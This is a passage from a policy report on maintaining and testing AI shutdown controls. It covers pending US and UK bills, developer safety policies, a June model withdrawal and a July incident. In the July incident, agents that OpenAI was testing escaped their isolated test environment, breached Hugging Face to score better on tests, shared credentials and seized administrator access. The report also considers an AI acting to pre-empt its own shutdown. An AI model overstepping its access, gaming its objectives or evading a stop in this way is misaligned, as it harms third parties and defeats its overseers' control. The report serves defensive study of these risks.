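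The clause might even protect a company whose control fails in an emergency. Suppose the government orders a shutdown and the shutdown script doesn't work, but the company didn't know it was broken. On a plain reading, the company has just discovered a technical defect and has 30 days to correct it. A court might refuse to apply the clause to such a complete failure, or might decide that a company "discovers" a fault when it should have known about it, but the bill's wording doesn't guarantee either result.

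There is also a good reason for a clause like this. If every fault were punishable from the day it arose, each failed test would give the government evidence against the company. Managers might then avoid testing, especially if they thought a real emergency was unlikely. The clause removes this deterrent but does not otherwise encourage companies to test.

Congress could keep that benefit and remove most of the harm by limiting the exemption to companies that test their controls on a set schedule, and by excluding faults discovered only during an emergency order. A company that tested every month and repaired the faults it found would still be safe from penalties.

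Thirty days is also a long time to run a powerful model without a working shutdown. If one emergency happens in ten years, as assumed earlier, the chance that it falls within a given 30-day repair period is about 1 in 120. That is ten times the chance for the 72 hours that nuclear plants generally get. The bill also doesn't require a substitute control during the repair.

### Emergency orders without a duty to prepare

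The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on the same day as the Kill Switch Act, focuses on the power to stop a model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's development or use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, even if no incident had occurred. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the Secretary could renew the final order after a new finding. The bill had not become law by early October either.

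The FRONTIER Act does not expressly require developers to have a shutdown control. It would require large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. An independent auditor would check every year whether the developer had followed its framework. The auditor would therefore notice that a developer had stopped running monthly shutdown tests only if the framework included them.

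Breaking an emergency order could cost a developer $10 million a day, and anyone who broke one wilfully could face up to ten years in prison. Such penalties are large, but they give companies little reason to test their controls in advance. Suppose an order comes once in ten years, and the developer's script has the 2.2 per cent chance of failing from the earlier example with yearly tests. If a failure delays the shutdown by one day, the expected penalty is:

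0.1 orders a year × 0.022 × $10 million = $22,000 a year

Monthly tests would reduce the expected penalty to about $1,800 a year. The extra testing would therefore save the developer roughly $20,000 a year, which might not pay for one engineer's time. A developer has other reasons to want a working shutdown, including the harm its model could do, but the penalty for disobeying a rare order adds little to them. A smaller penalty for skipping a scheduled test would probably change more companies' behaviour, because a company that skipped its tests could expect to pay it.

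The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from placing new obligations on developers for outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risks. A state could probably still require a developer to test its own shutdown control, but perhaps not to have an outside auditor confirm the results. States could continue to regulate deployers, so the duty in Montana's early draft would probably be allowed.

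If Congress passed both the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act, it would have to reconcile them. Under the FRONTIER Act, another law could authorise the government to restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only if that law expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act currently doesn't, so a developer might challenge some of the emergency orders issued under it. The separate duty to maintain a shutdown capability would probably still apply, because it doesn't restrict the use of a model.

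### Compulsory exercises in the UK

*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, a proposal in the UK Parliament, would require operators to practise shutdowns. It would also let the government take powers to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that run in them, in an emergency with a catastrophic risk. The Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled it with eleven co-sponsors from several parties. As of June 3, 2026, the House of Commons had not considered it.

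If the government took these powers, it would also have to make rules for the operators of data centres that train or run AI systems. Operators would need the technical equipment to carry out a shutdown order and a secure way to receive one. They would also have to hold "regular emergency exercises" to ensure that they could do both. Breaking these rules would be a criminal offence.

An exercise like this could uncover faults that a test of the equipment alone would miss, such as an order sent to someone who has left the company, or night staff who don't have permission to cut the power. An exercise that ended with a phone call would show only that someone had answered, but the amendment doesn't specify how realistic the exercises must be or how often they must take place. The government would have to decide both in its regulations.

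The amendment is also about data centres, which limits what its exercises could test. In the hosted-model example, the cloud host would practise switching off the servers, but the insurer would not practise stopping its agents or moving claims to manual work. However, most of the laws and bills described above place no duties on the cloud host, which may be the only company able to stop the model if the developer can't.

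| Proposal | Who must be ready | Upkeep between uses | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montana draft | Deployers in critical infrastructure | Review and test a policy every year | Legislature removed the duty before passing the Act in 2025 |
| SB 1047 | Developers of the most powerful models and some operators of computing clusters | Have a full-shutdown capability | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
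| Kill Switch Act | Companies with large AI revenues | Maintain a capability; no test named | In a House subcommittee since July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of the most powerful models | No express shutdown duty; yearly audit of the developer's own framework | Introduced in July 2026; not law by early October |
| Amendment NC12 | Data centre operators | Regular emergency exercises | Not considered by June 3, 2026 |

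### A duty for everyone who can stop the system

Perez proposes a broader duty. Every company that controls a point where an agentic system could be stopped would have to maintain its ability to stop the system there, and do so when ordered. In the hosted-model example, this would bind the developer, the insurer and the cloud host, and perhaps also the processor makers and electricity suppliers. The companies would need a joint plan before the system went into use.

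The duty comes with a new government power. The agency that oversees the system could order companies that supply computing power, or that connect agents to other services, to interrupt specific activities that threatened serious and imminent harm. The agency would have to give its reasons for each order and the conditions for restarting, and the order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed that it was still necessary. The companies could ask for a prompt review.

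Perez also wants hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to keep essential services going during an AI interruption, if only at a defined minimum level, such as being able to sort patients or authorise payments. Regulators in each sector would set that minimum. It would be a performance standard for fallbacks, much like the minimum performance that nuclear rules set for safety equipment.

Like the Kill Switch Act, the proposal uses the word "maintain" without explaining how anyone would check that a company was doing so. It includes tests only for restoring essential records from offline copies, and sets no test interval or repair deadline for the stop controls. A legislature that adopted the duty would have to add both, or companies could appear to comply without working controls until the first emergency. It could borrow the test schedule from DORA.

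#### Cost

A duty this broad would be expensive, and the expense would recur because each significant change to the software could require another test. A clinic that uses one agent to book appointments can't afford engineers who only test emergency controls, as a large developer can. A full test at a data centre might also interrupt service for customers who have nothing to do with AI.

The bills in Congress limit the cost of compliance by exempting smaller companies. This is easy to administer, but a company's revenue is a poor measure of how much harm its AI could do. The bills could exempt a small company whose agent controls a water supply and cover a large one whose chatbot only writes advertisements. A better rule would tie the duty to the harm a failed shutdown could cause. The clinic might then need only a way to turn the agent off and an occasional check that the receptionist can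 still book appointments without it.

#### Misuse

A control that can stop a widely used AI system is an attractive target. An attacker who could fake a shutdown order might shut down a hospital's software or stop a bank's payments. Regular exercises could increase the danger by showing more people how the control works. Perez therefore argues that companies must verify who issued a stop command and whether that person had the authority to do so. The agent being stopped should have no part in this check.

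This protection makes the control less likely to work in an emergency. Every extra password or approval can expire or depend on someone who has left the company. A company that strengthens the security of its shutdown control should therefore retest it with the people who would have to give the approvals.

Governments can also misuse the control. Under the FRONTIER Act, courts generally could not review a provisional order before the Secretary issued a final one, so a mistaken order might keep a model offline for weeks. Perez's proposal has stronger safeguards, such as prompt review. Still, this objection is mainly about who may order a shutdown and when. A working control is useful to the developer and the insurer even if the government has no power over it.

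#### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so that anyone can download and run the model. The developer can't shut down those copies, however well it maintains its own controls. SB 1047 accounted for this by covering only copies under the developer's control. The Kill Switch Act applies to companies that offer access through a hosted service or similar means, so a company that only published weights might not be covered. The Secretary could consider how a company releases its weights when updating the bill's definitions, but a shutdown would still require someone able to carry it out.

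A duty on whoever runs the model would close part of this gap. If the insurer downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on a rented server, the insurer and the cloud host could both stop it. The British amendment would apply to such a model whenever it ran in a covered data centre, whoever developed it. Neither approach would help much with copies on thousands of private computers.

Some researchers have suggested building the control into the processors. Perez describes proposals for chips that would keep working only if the manufacturer or a regulator regularly renewed their authorisation. If the renewal system broke, the chips would stop and their owners would complain, so the failure would not go unnoticed. But such a fault could also shut down every hospital and bank that relied on those chips, so they would need working fallbacks.

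## What have AI developers promised, and what happened when they had to stop a system?

The law rarely requires a working shutdown control, so much depends on what developers promise and do voluntarily. In 2026, two developers had to stop systems at short notice. Anthropic withdrew two models in June, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had to stop its own agents in July.

### What the companies have promised

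Several large developers publish policies on how they will handle dangerous models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that three early policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if the company's safeguards were too weak.

A company can often keep this promise to stop without any standby control, by cancelling its next training run or postponing a release. Perez recounts that OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model in June 2026 at the US government's request, which didn't require switching anything off. But if customers are already using a model, someone has to shut it down, and the promise is of little use if the shutdown control is broken.

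The policies that METR reviewed specify when companies evaluate their models, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment. These evaluations measure what a model can do, so a company could follow the schedule exactly without ever testing the script it would use to shut a system down.

Anthropic has made a more specific promise about stopping misuse. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a strategy of making the model's safeguards hard to bypass and monitoring its use "to quickly detect and shut down any successful attacks". The company reports that its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards, and that none found a method that bypassed them across the board. The statement gives no comparable result for shutting down attacks,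 such as how long Anthropic takes to cut off a successful attacker.

OpenAI's main policy on severe risks is its Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how its practices fit California's law on advanced AI and the EU code of practice, which covers the risk of losing the ability to shut a model down. The new framework applies to models that OpenAI has released, but to internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. This limit soon mattered, because the model that OpenAI most urgently had to stop in July was a research prototype that it never meant to release.

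In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating checks on how capable new models are. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Perez objects that such proposals address the pace of development but not how to stop a system that is already running. Embedded evaluators could still help with this if companies let them see shutdown test records or ask why none exist.

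### June: withdrawing two models from everyone

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received the order to bar foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

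It is unclear how long the shutdown of Fable took. Anthropic said that evening that it was removing access, but did not say when the last customer lost it. According to an Axios headline from the next day, which Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down. A developer that ran timed shutdown tests would have its own figure to publish.

Restoring access took much longer. Anthropic first trained an automatic filter to block the bypass of Fable's safeguards that the government had cited. The government lifted its controls on June 30, and Fable returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. In *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, McCann (2026) counted 19 days of suspension and reported that access through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft would follow. Perez points out that the return was staged and depended on evidence, and that current laws on stopping AI almost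 entirely neglect how a system should restart.

The withdrawal is good evidence that Anthropic could remove a model from a very large number of customers at short notice. It is weaker evidence about controls that have sat unused, because Fable had been public for only three days. The engineers who had just set up access to the model were probably still working on it, and little of the surrounding software had had time to change. Developers also routinely retire old models, so parts of the procedure may have been in regular use. By the arithmetic for passed tests, one success shows with 95 per cent confidence only that a control fails less than 95 per cent of the times it is needed.

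Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers whose software worked with one of them had a fallback. The insurer in the hosted-model example would have had to find out on a Friday evening, without warning, whether its software worked with another model.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to evaluate whether they need controls that identify users' nationality. Such a control would also go unused until the next order. It would need more upkeep than a full withdrawal of access, because it would depend on accurate records about people who change jobs, share accounts and sometimes change nationality. A developer that built one would be wise to keep the full withdrawal working too, in case the records were wrong.

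### July: stopping agents that had attacked another company

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards to see their full ability, and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. The agents still reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to do better on their tests. About 1,200 agents were in contact with one another and about 700 joined the attack, according to an outside investigation that Perez cites.

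The table follows the account that OpenAI gave in its technical report on the incident in August.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test run need not stop |
| July 5 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, and takes it offline |
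| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 19 | OpenAI receives a new alert and begins stopping the runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
| July 23 | OpenAI's staff report that the research model and its relatives are shut down |
| July 29 | OpenAI shuts down one more version that it had missed |

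#### Hugging Face ended the break-in

Hugging Face stopped the attack on its systems without knowing who was behind it. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion. Staff then closed the flaws that had let the attackers in, cancelled stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines.

None of this stopped the agents, which were running on OpenAI's servers. Over the next six days they turned to OpenAI's internal networks. Hugging Face could protect itself, but it could not shut down the model, and it could not ask the operator to do so without knowing who the operator was.

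The attackers moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The company has since improved its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that warnings did not always arrive that quickly before.

Hugging Face also needed a fallback to analyse the attack. It first tried AI models hosted by other companies, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. Staff switched to an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on the company's own machines, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Hugging Face now advises other companies to have such a model checked and ready before an incident. Its improvised fallback worked, but a company without the necessary hardware or expertise might have lost days.

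#### OpenAI had earlier chances to stop

The alert on June 27 came two weeks before the attack. Responders traced the activity to the right test and saw that agents were using an internal service to communicate and move through the network, but they advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The test was supposed to produce attacks on software, so activity that would have alarmed staff elsewhere may have looked normal. Nobody tried to use a stop control that day, so nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that one failed.

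OpenAI interrupted the tests in early July, after the agents' activity caused an outage. It removed the credentials the agents had been sharing, blocked the weakness it knew about and resumed the tests on July 7. The next day, agents were on the internet again. The leaders in charge of the response did not know what the other team had seen in May, or how important the agents' communication was. A rule about who may approve a restart, and what they must know first, might have helped with the decision to resume, but better maintenance of the shutdown control would not have.

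Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely accepts this, and acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

#### The shutdown took ten days to complete

On July 19, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained administrator control of a research cluster.

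Besides ending the runs, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, ended 6 of the agents' programs and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages, all in the first hours of July 20. On July 19, agents running a different model had regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. Ending the runs without removing such material might therefore have protected OpenAI only until the next test.

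OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20, nine days after it began. It had contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After the alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face replied that its own investigation had already led it to replace two of them and had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced the link on July 21, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

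Stopping the research model took longer than stopping the tests. By July 23, staff had reported that every workload using the model or closely related models had stopped, and OpenAI had locked away the weights. On July 25, the company stopped all training and use of the model and the models derived from it. On July 29, it found and shut down another version from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic.

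That last version shows how a shutdown can appear complete when it isn't, since a test that checked only the busiest versions would have passed. Research companies save many versions of a model during training, and a lightly used one is easy to forget because few people would notice whether it was running.

OpenAI's account includes no record of earlier shutdown tests, so it is impossible to say whether the ten days reflect a control that had deteriorated, one that OpenAI had never built for this purpose, or a difficult emergency. A record of a successful test in June, for example, would have suggested that the emergency was the reason.

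#### What OpenAI changed

Right after the incident, OpenAI paused the use of its most advanced models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how staff then reviewed the work item by item to decide what could resume. A significant amount was still paused in mid-August, and safety research was to resume first. As at Anthropic in June, the broad stop was much quicker than deciding what could safely continue.

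The company has also changed how it decides to stop a run, though several of the tools were unfinished in August.

| Change | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Page safety, security and research staff after the most severe alerts | In use |
| Pause the activity unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | In use |
| End a test automatically if nobody answers the page | In development |
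| Halt tests across the company by type of work, agent or task | In development |
| Shut down automatically in severe cases | Long-term goal |

The 30-minute rule may be the most important change. On June 27, responders could let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they are expected to pause it unless they can rule out a problem. But the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, and the June 27 alert might not have qualified. Staff could also disagree about whether an alert is false if it correctly describes behaviour they expected from the test.

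OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects a problem, so a pause should follow within about an hour. On July 11, the agents obtained internal credentials from Hugging Face at 4:38 UTC and shared them 26 minutes later, but they didn't run their first confirmed command on its servers until 16:07. A pause after an hour would have been too late to protect the credentials, but it would have come more than ten hours before that command.

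OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but the company had already used the incident to make the monitoring better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so catching the same incident may be weak evidence that it would catch the next one. The monitoring also adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, so there will be pressure to limit it.

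OpenAI plans regular tests of some controls. It warns in its technical report that security gaps often come from "several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks", which is how the insurer's payment cut-off stopped working in the hosted-model example. The company is adding automatic checks that its controls work as intended, and using its own models to look for weaknesses by attacking its test environments. These plans mostly concern containing agents and detecting trouble. The report doesn't describe any test of the new tool for halting runs, though the tool could miss a run if someone had labelled it with the wrong type or task.

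### A monitor tested on past cases

OpenAI has published one result that comes close to a test of a stop control. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a different internal model, trained to work on tasks for long periods. During limited use by staff, the model behaved in unwanted ways that tests before deployment had not caught, so OpenAI paused access.

Before restoring limited access, engineers added a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user. They tested it by replaying a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and that it rated every action they missed as low severity.

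This was a sensible test, and publishing the misses makes it more credible. But it covered situations that OpenAI already knew about, so we don't know how well the monitor would catch new kinds of misbehaviour. The reported result is also about detection, and a monitor could detect every unwanted action but fail to pause the session because its connection to the session was faulty.

The user decides whether to resume after a pause, so false alarms are easy to correct and there is less temptation to disable the monitor. But the user also wants the task finished and may dismiss a genuine warning, much as OpenAI's responders did in June.

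### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

Perez looked for broader evidence in about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm. Two language models from different laboratories independently classified each incident, following rules he had fixed in advance. Of the 1,213 incidents he kept, roughly 80 per cent involved no stop.

Where a stop was possible but absent, technical capacity was usually what was lacking only in cases of physical harm or agentic systems. Cases of harm to information, the economy or society mostly lacked the legal authority or an institution with the power to act.

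Setting the rules in advance made it harder to adjust them to get a convenient answer, and using models from two laboratories reduced the risk that one model's tendencies would shape the result. But language models learn from much of the same text and can share mistakes, so agreement between them doesn't prove that a classification is right. The models also had to judge whether a stop had been possible, and an incident record may not contain enough information to settle that.

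The 80 per cent figure probably makes successful stops look rarer than they are, because a system stopped before it does any damage may never enter a collection of harmful incidents. The figure is a share of recorded harms, so it doesn't measure the chance that a shutdown control fails when needed.

A single label can also hide much of what happened. In the Hugging Face case, on-call staff decided against a stop in June, Hugging Face ended the break-in in July, and OpenAI stopped the agents almost a week later. Someone could reasonably classify this as an incident in which the agents were stopped or as one in which people failed to use a stop they had.

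Most importantly for the duty to keep controls working, the classification doesn't separate controls that nobody built from ones that broke through neglect. Readers could tell these apart only if incident reports gave the date and result of the control's last test.

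## How can an AI shutdown control be tested and maintained?

The most realistic test of a shutdown control stops a service that customers are using, so it will always be rare. Smaller tests can find many of the same faults, and evidence from ordinary software suggests that even simple ones are worth running.

That evidence concerns error-handling code, which runs only after something has gone wrong and so, like a shutdown script, is idle most of the time. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) examined 198 randomly selected failures of five widely used programs that store or process data on many machines at once. In 48 of these failures, all or most users lost normal access to the system. In 92 per cent of those 48, the software had detected an error it could have survived but handled it wrongly.

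Some of the mistakes were crude. In one program, the developers had left only a log message and a "TODO" note in place of error-handling code. When the rare error occurred, a user had to log in to each of 4,000 machines to kill programs that were still running. Yuan and colleagues judge that simple tests of the error-handling code could have caught the faults in 58 per cent of the 48 cases.

The study covered only failures, so its figures don't show how often error handling works, and none of the five programs was an AI system. But these programs had probably been tested much more than a typical shutdown script, and many of the faults survived because nobody had ever run the faulty lines.

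### Give every control an owner

On January 31, 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, meant to erase a spare database but started erasing the main one. About 300 gigabytes were gone before the engineer stopped the command. Colleagues looked for the daily backup and found the storage folder empty. The backup program was too old for GitLab's database, so it failed each time it ran. It emailed error notices, but the receiving mail system rejected them because they weren't properly signed.

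According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), nobody had tested the backup procedure regularly because nobody was responsible for testing it. The site was down for about 18 hours, and users lost about six hours of changes to their projects and comments.

AI developers' published policies leave a similar gap. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* uses those policies and current laws to describe how a typical AI company controls the models it runs internally. The company can pause or restrict a model, or fall back on a weaker trusted model or on people, but the documents don't specify who would make that decision or what information it would be based on. They do name an executive who can approve temporary internal use of a model before a full audit. Companies may have given someone the job of stopping a model without saying so publicly,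 but outsiders can't check.

A maintenance programme should start by listing the standby controls and naming an owner for each. The owner must notice when a test is overdue and have the authority to order repairs, but doesn't have to run the tests.

The company also needs an up-to-date list of what each control has to stop. Barnett and colleagues include finding the hardware that a rogue AI is running on among their emergency measures, but warn that this could be effectively impossible. It is much easier for a hosted model if the developer has kept the list current. The best source for the list is evidence of what is running, such as the cloud host's bills. Bills can reveal a forgotten version of a model, like the one OpenAI missed until July 29, because someone still pays for its servers even though it might not appear in anyone's plans.

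### Decide what counts as working

A shutdown script can finish without errors and still leave the model running. Before testing, the owner should decide how quickly the system must stop, how many copies may remain, and what a safe state looks like.

Testers should time a shutdown from the moment an alert reaches someone who can act on it. Suppose an engineer needs 4 minutes to log in and 20 minutes to find the colleague who must approve the shutdown, and the script then takes 90 seconds. The shutdown takes more than 25 minutes, but a test of the script alone would measure only the last 90 seconds. In July, OpenAI took about five and a half hours to start the shutdown after an alert.

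The record of a shutdown test should give the number of copies still running and their versions, because a percentage can obscure how many remain. If a developer runs 2,000 copies of its model, a script that stops 99.5 per cent of them leaves ten running. That may be tolerable if the developer is withdrawing the model because it gives poor advice, but not if attackers control the ten copies.

Defining a safe state is hardest for the insurer. Suppose its agents mark a claim as paid and then order the payment. If a shutdown stops an agent between those two steps, the claimant never receives the money, but the records show a closed case.

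| Control | Owner | Example of success |
|---|---|---|
| Close the service | Developer's head of operations | No copy of any version answers requests after 10 minutes |
| Switch off the servers | Cloud host's duty manager | Servers are off within 30 minutes, without using the developer's login |
| Cancel the agents' keys | Insurer's security manager | Mail, claims and payment systems refuse every key |
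| Stop agents at work | Insurer's systems manager | No program or queued job remains, and every payment is either complete or cancelled |
| Move to a backup | Insurer's head of claims | The backup handles a normal day's claims |

The times are only examples. A company should set them by how much harm the system could do before it stops.

### What each test finds and misses

| Test | What it can find | What it misses |
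|---|---|---|
| Check credentials and settings | Expired keys, staff who have left, a script aimed at a dummy copy | Whether the stop works |
| Dry run, in which the script lists what it would stop | Missing servers or versions, steps in the wrong order | Faults in the commands it doesn't send |
| Stop a small share of traffic | Commands that real servers refuse | Rare faulty servers, and problems that appear only when everything stops |
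| Stop a full test copy | Many software faults, including some that depend on other failures | Differences between the copy and the real service |
| Unannounced full drill | Slow decisions, missing permissions, wrong phone numbers | Emergencies unlike the rehearsed one |
| Restore service | Overload, lost settings, repeated payments | Whether it is safe to restart after a real emergency |

#### Checks that stop nothing

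The developer can automate a daily check of credentials and settings. It's better for the check to report every success, and for a separate system to raise an alarm when a report doesn't arrive, than to rely on a failure message that may not get through, as happened with GitLab's rejected emails.

A dry run is most useful if engineers compare its output with the list of copies that are actually running. But it ends just before the commands that matter most, so it can't find faults that running them would reveal. In 23 per cent of the catastrophic failures that Yuan and colleagues studied, the error-handling code was so wrong that running each line once would have exposed the fault.

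#### Stopping a small share of traffic

If a hosted model runs on 1,000 servers and the shutdown command fails on 5 of them, a test on 10 randomly chosen servers has about a 5 per cent chance of including a faulty one. Testing 100 servers raises the chance to about 41 per cent. If the developer shuts down a different 100 each week, it will test every server within ten weeks.

Customers may not notice these tests, because the remaining servers can take over their requests. For the same reason, the tests don't show what the insurer's agents do when the model stops answering. To find out, the developer could ask a few customers to volunteer for a short interruption.

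#### Stopping a test copy

A test copy of the service doesn't have to be large. Yuan and colleagues found that three machines or fewer were enough to reproduce 98 per cent of the failures, even though the failures typically occurred on much larger systems. But 38 per cent occurred only in systems that had been running for a long time, so a new test copy could miss them. Engineers can sometimes get around this by imitating the effects of age, for example by filling the copy's storage or letting its keys expire.

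On a test copy, engineers can also create conditions that would be too dangerous on the real service. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* is a good source of ideas. Its researchers used a language model to generate about 250 ways for control of an AI system to fail, checked them, and had another copy of the model group them into more general types. Six of those types suggest tests for the hosted-model example:

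| How a stop can fail | Possible test |
|---|---|
| An agent keeps its access through a stored login | Cancel a key while the agent is logged in, then see whether it can still make a payment |
| A program that the agent started keeps running | Let an agent start a second program, stop the agent and look for the program |
| The system has moved to servers that the command doesn't reach | Move a copy of the model before running the script |
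| The program has to cooperate in its own shutdown | Freeze an agent so that it can't respond, then stop it |
| The stop interrupts a task | Stop an agent after it marks a claim as paid but before it orders the payment |
| Other software has already passed on the output | Put a payment in the queue, stop the agent and see whether the payment goes through |

The paper also includes the possibility that an AI system, unlike a sticking valve, could notice the stop command and quickly do something before it takes effect. To check for this, engineers would have to record everything a test agent does between the command and the stop.

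The researchers derived these possible scenarios from public documents, so they don't show how often each failure happens. Still, 19 of the paper's 35 types concern what the controller decides or what information it receives, and in most of these the controller is a person. Testing only the script would miss these 19 types.

#### Unannounced drills

A full drill tests those people. In the hosted-model example, the developer, the insurer and the cloud host might agree on a month for the drill, but only one organiser at each company would know the day. The organisers could call off the drill if a real problem arose and reassure anyone who mistook it for an attack.

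Drills help only with the kinds of emergency they imitate. On October 4, 2021, commands issued during routine maintenance cut the connections between the data centres of Facebook (now Meta). The outage lasted about six hours, according to Richard (2022) in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*.

Facebook (2021) explained the day after the outage that its engineers could not reach the data centres over the normal network, and that the separate backup network was also down. Many of the internal tools for investigating outages had stopped working too. The company sent engineers to the data centres, but the buildings were designed to be hard to enter and the equipment hard to alter, even in person.

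Facebook ran drills, which it called "storms", that took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. But it had never simulated losing the network that connected all of its data centres.

During a shutdown drill, an AI developer should take away some of the tools that staff expect to have. For example, the organiser could forbid them to use the company's chat system and normal login. If nobody can shut down the model without those tools, the developer has found a fault that no test of the shutdown script would have revealed.

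#### Restoring service

Restarting can be as difficult as stopping. A Facebook engineer quoted in Data Center Frontier's *Facebook* said that power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and that a sudden return to normal could have damaged electrical systems or overloaded stored data. The storm drills helped because staff had practised bringing systems back gradually. Facebook reported that its services returned without further failure across its systems.

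Delayed requests could overload a hosted model when it restarts. Suppose the model normally uses 80 per cent of its capacity and the developer shuts it down for two hours. If customers resend all the delayed requests, the developer has only the spare 20 per cent to handle them, so clearing the backlog takes eight hours. The developer could readmit customers in groups to avoid overload. The insurer would also have to check that its agents don't order the same payment twice.

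### When to test

The developer needs both a calendar and a rule for changes. For the hosted model, a reasonable schedule might be:

- every day: an automatic check of credentials and settings
- after every relevant change: a dry run and a quick stop of a small test copy
- every week: a stop of a different tenth of the servers
- every month, and before each new model: a full stop of a larger test copy
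- every year: an unannounced drill with the insurer and the cloud host, ending with a restart

Engineers can decide which changes are relevant by tracing everything the shutdown uses, such as the login service, the keys and the list of servers. The software that releases changes can then block any change to those parts until the test passes. The insurer could trigger a test whenever someone creates a new key for an agent. This would have caught the second payment tool in the earlier example, because the agents presumably needed a key to use it.

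A new model should always count as a relevant change. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* notes that a company can replace a model overnight while its monitoring is still tuned to the old one. The new model may also run on servers that the shutdown script doesn't cover.

At the yearly drill, the owners should check that every control on the list still exists. The paper describes how staff might remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, especially if they receive too many alerts. Standby controls normally go unused for long periods, so a lack of activity doesn't show that a control is unnecessary, even though each removal seems reasonable. The paper presents this as a possibility and gives no evidence of how often it happens.

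### When a test fails

The owner should log an impairment as soon as a test fails, without waiting to find the cause. The log should give the dates of the failure and the last successful test, because the control may have broken at any time between them. It should also state the substitute control, the repair deadline and who can extend it. All three companies in the hosted-model example should be able to see the log, so that two of them don't take controls out of service at the same time.

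During this period, the strict rule in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* would bar the AI system from safety-relevant actions until the company can again safely roll it back or shut it down. Unlike the nuclear rule, it allows no fixed time for repairs. The researchers derived the rule by listing hazards and turning each one into a requirement. It is therefore based on reasoning about how systems fail, and nobody has shown how well it works in practice.

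The rule's strictness depends on which actions count as safety-relevant. If all of them do, one broken script would stop the insurer's agents completely. On a narrower reading, the agents could still read claims and draft letters, but couldn't order payments until the payment cut-off worked again. The narrower reading seems better for most businesses because it removes much of the danger without stopping all the work, but it only helps if the system is built to let engineers turn off risky actions separately.

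A tested substitute might also satisfy the rule, since the company could then shut the system down again. The paper lists other ways to stop a system after a failed shutdown has caused harm, including cutting it off from the network, revoking its credentials and terminating it at the infrastructure level. A company would do better to prepare one of these in advance. The substitute should not share the original fault. If the shutdown script failed because of the login service, for example, the cloud host's staff need a way to switch off the servers without that service.

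After the repair, engineers should repeat the test that failed, because a different test might pass even if the fault remains. A second person should then confirm that the control is switched on and set to act on the real service. The owner should release the substitute and close the log entry only after that confirmation.

### Should the backup ever be idle?

A company could avoid many dormant failures by using its backup all the time. Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* recommends this, arguing that rarely used fallbacks are hard to test and often make an outage worse.

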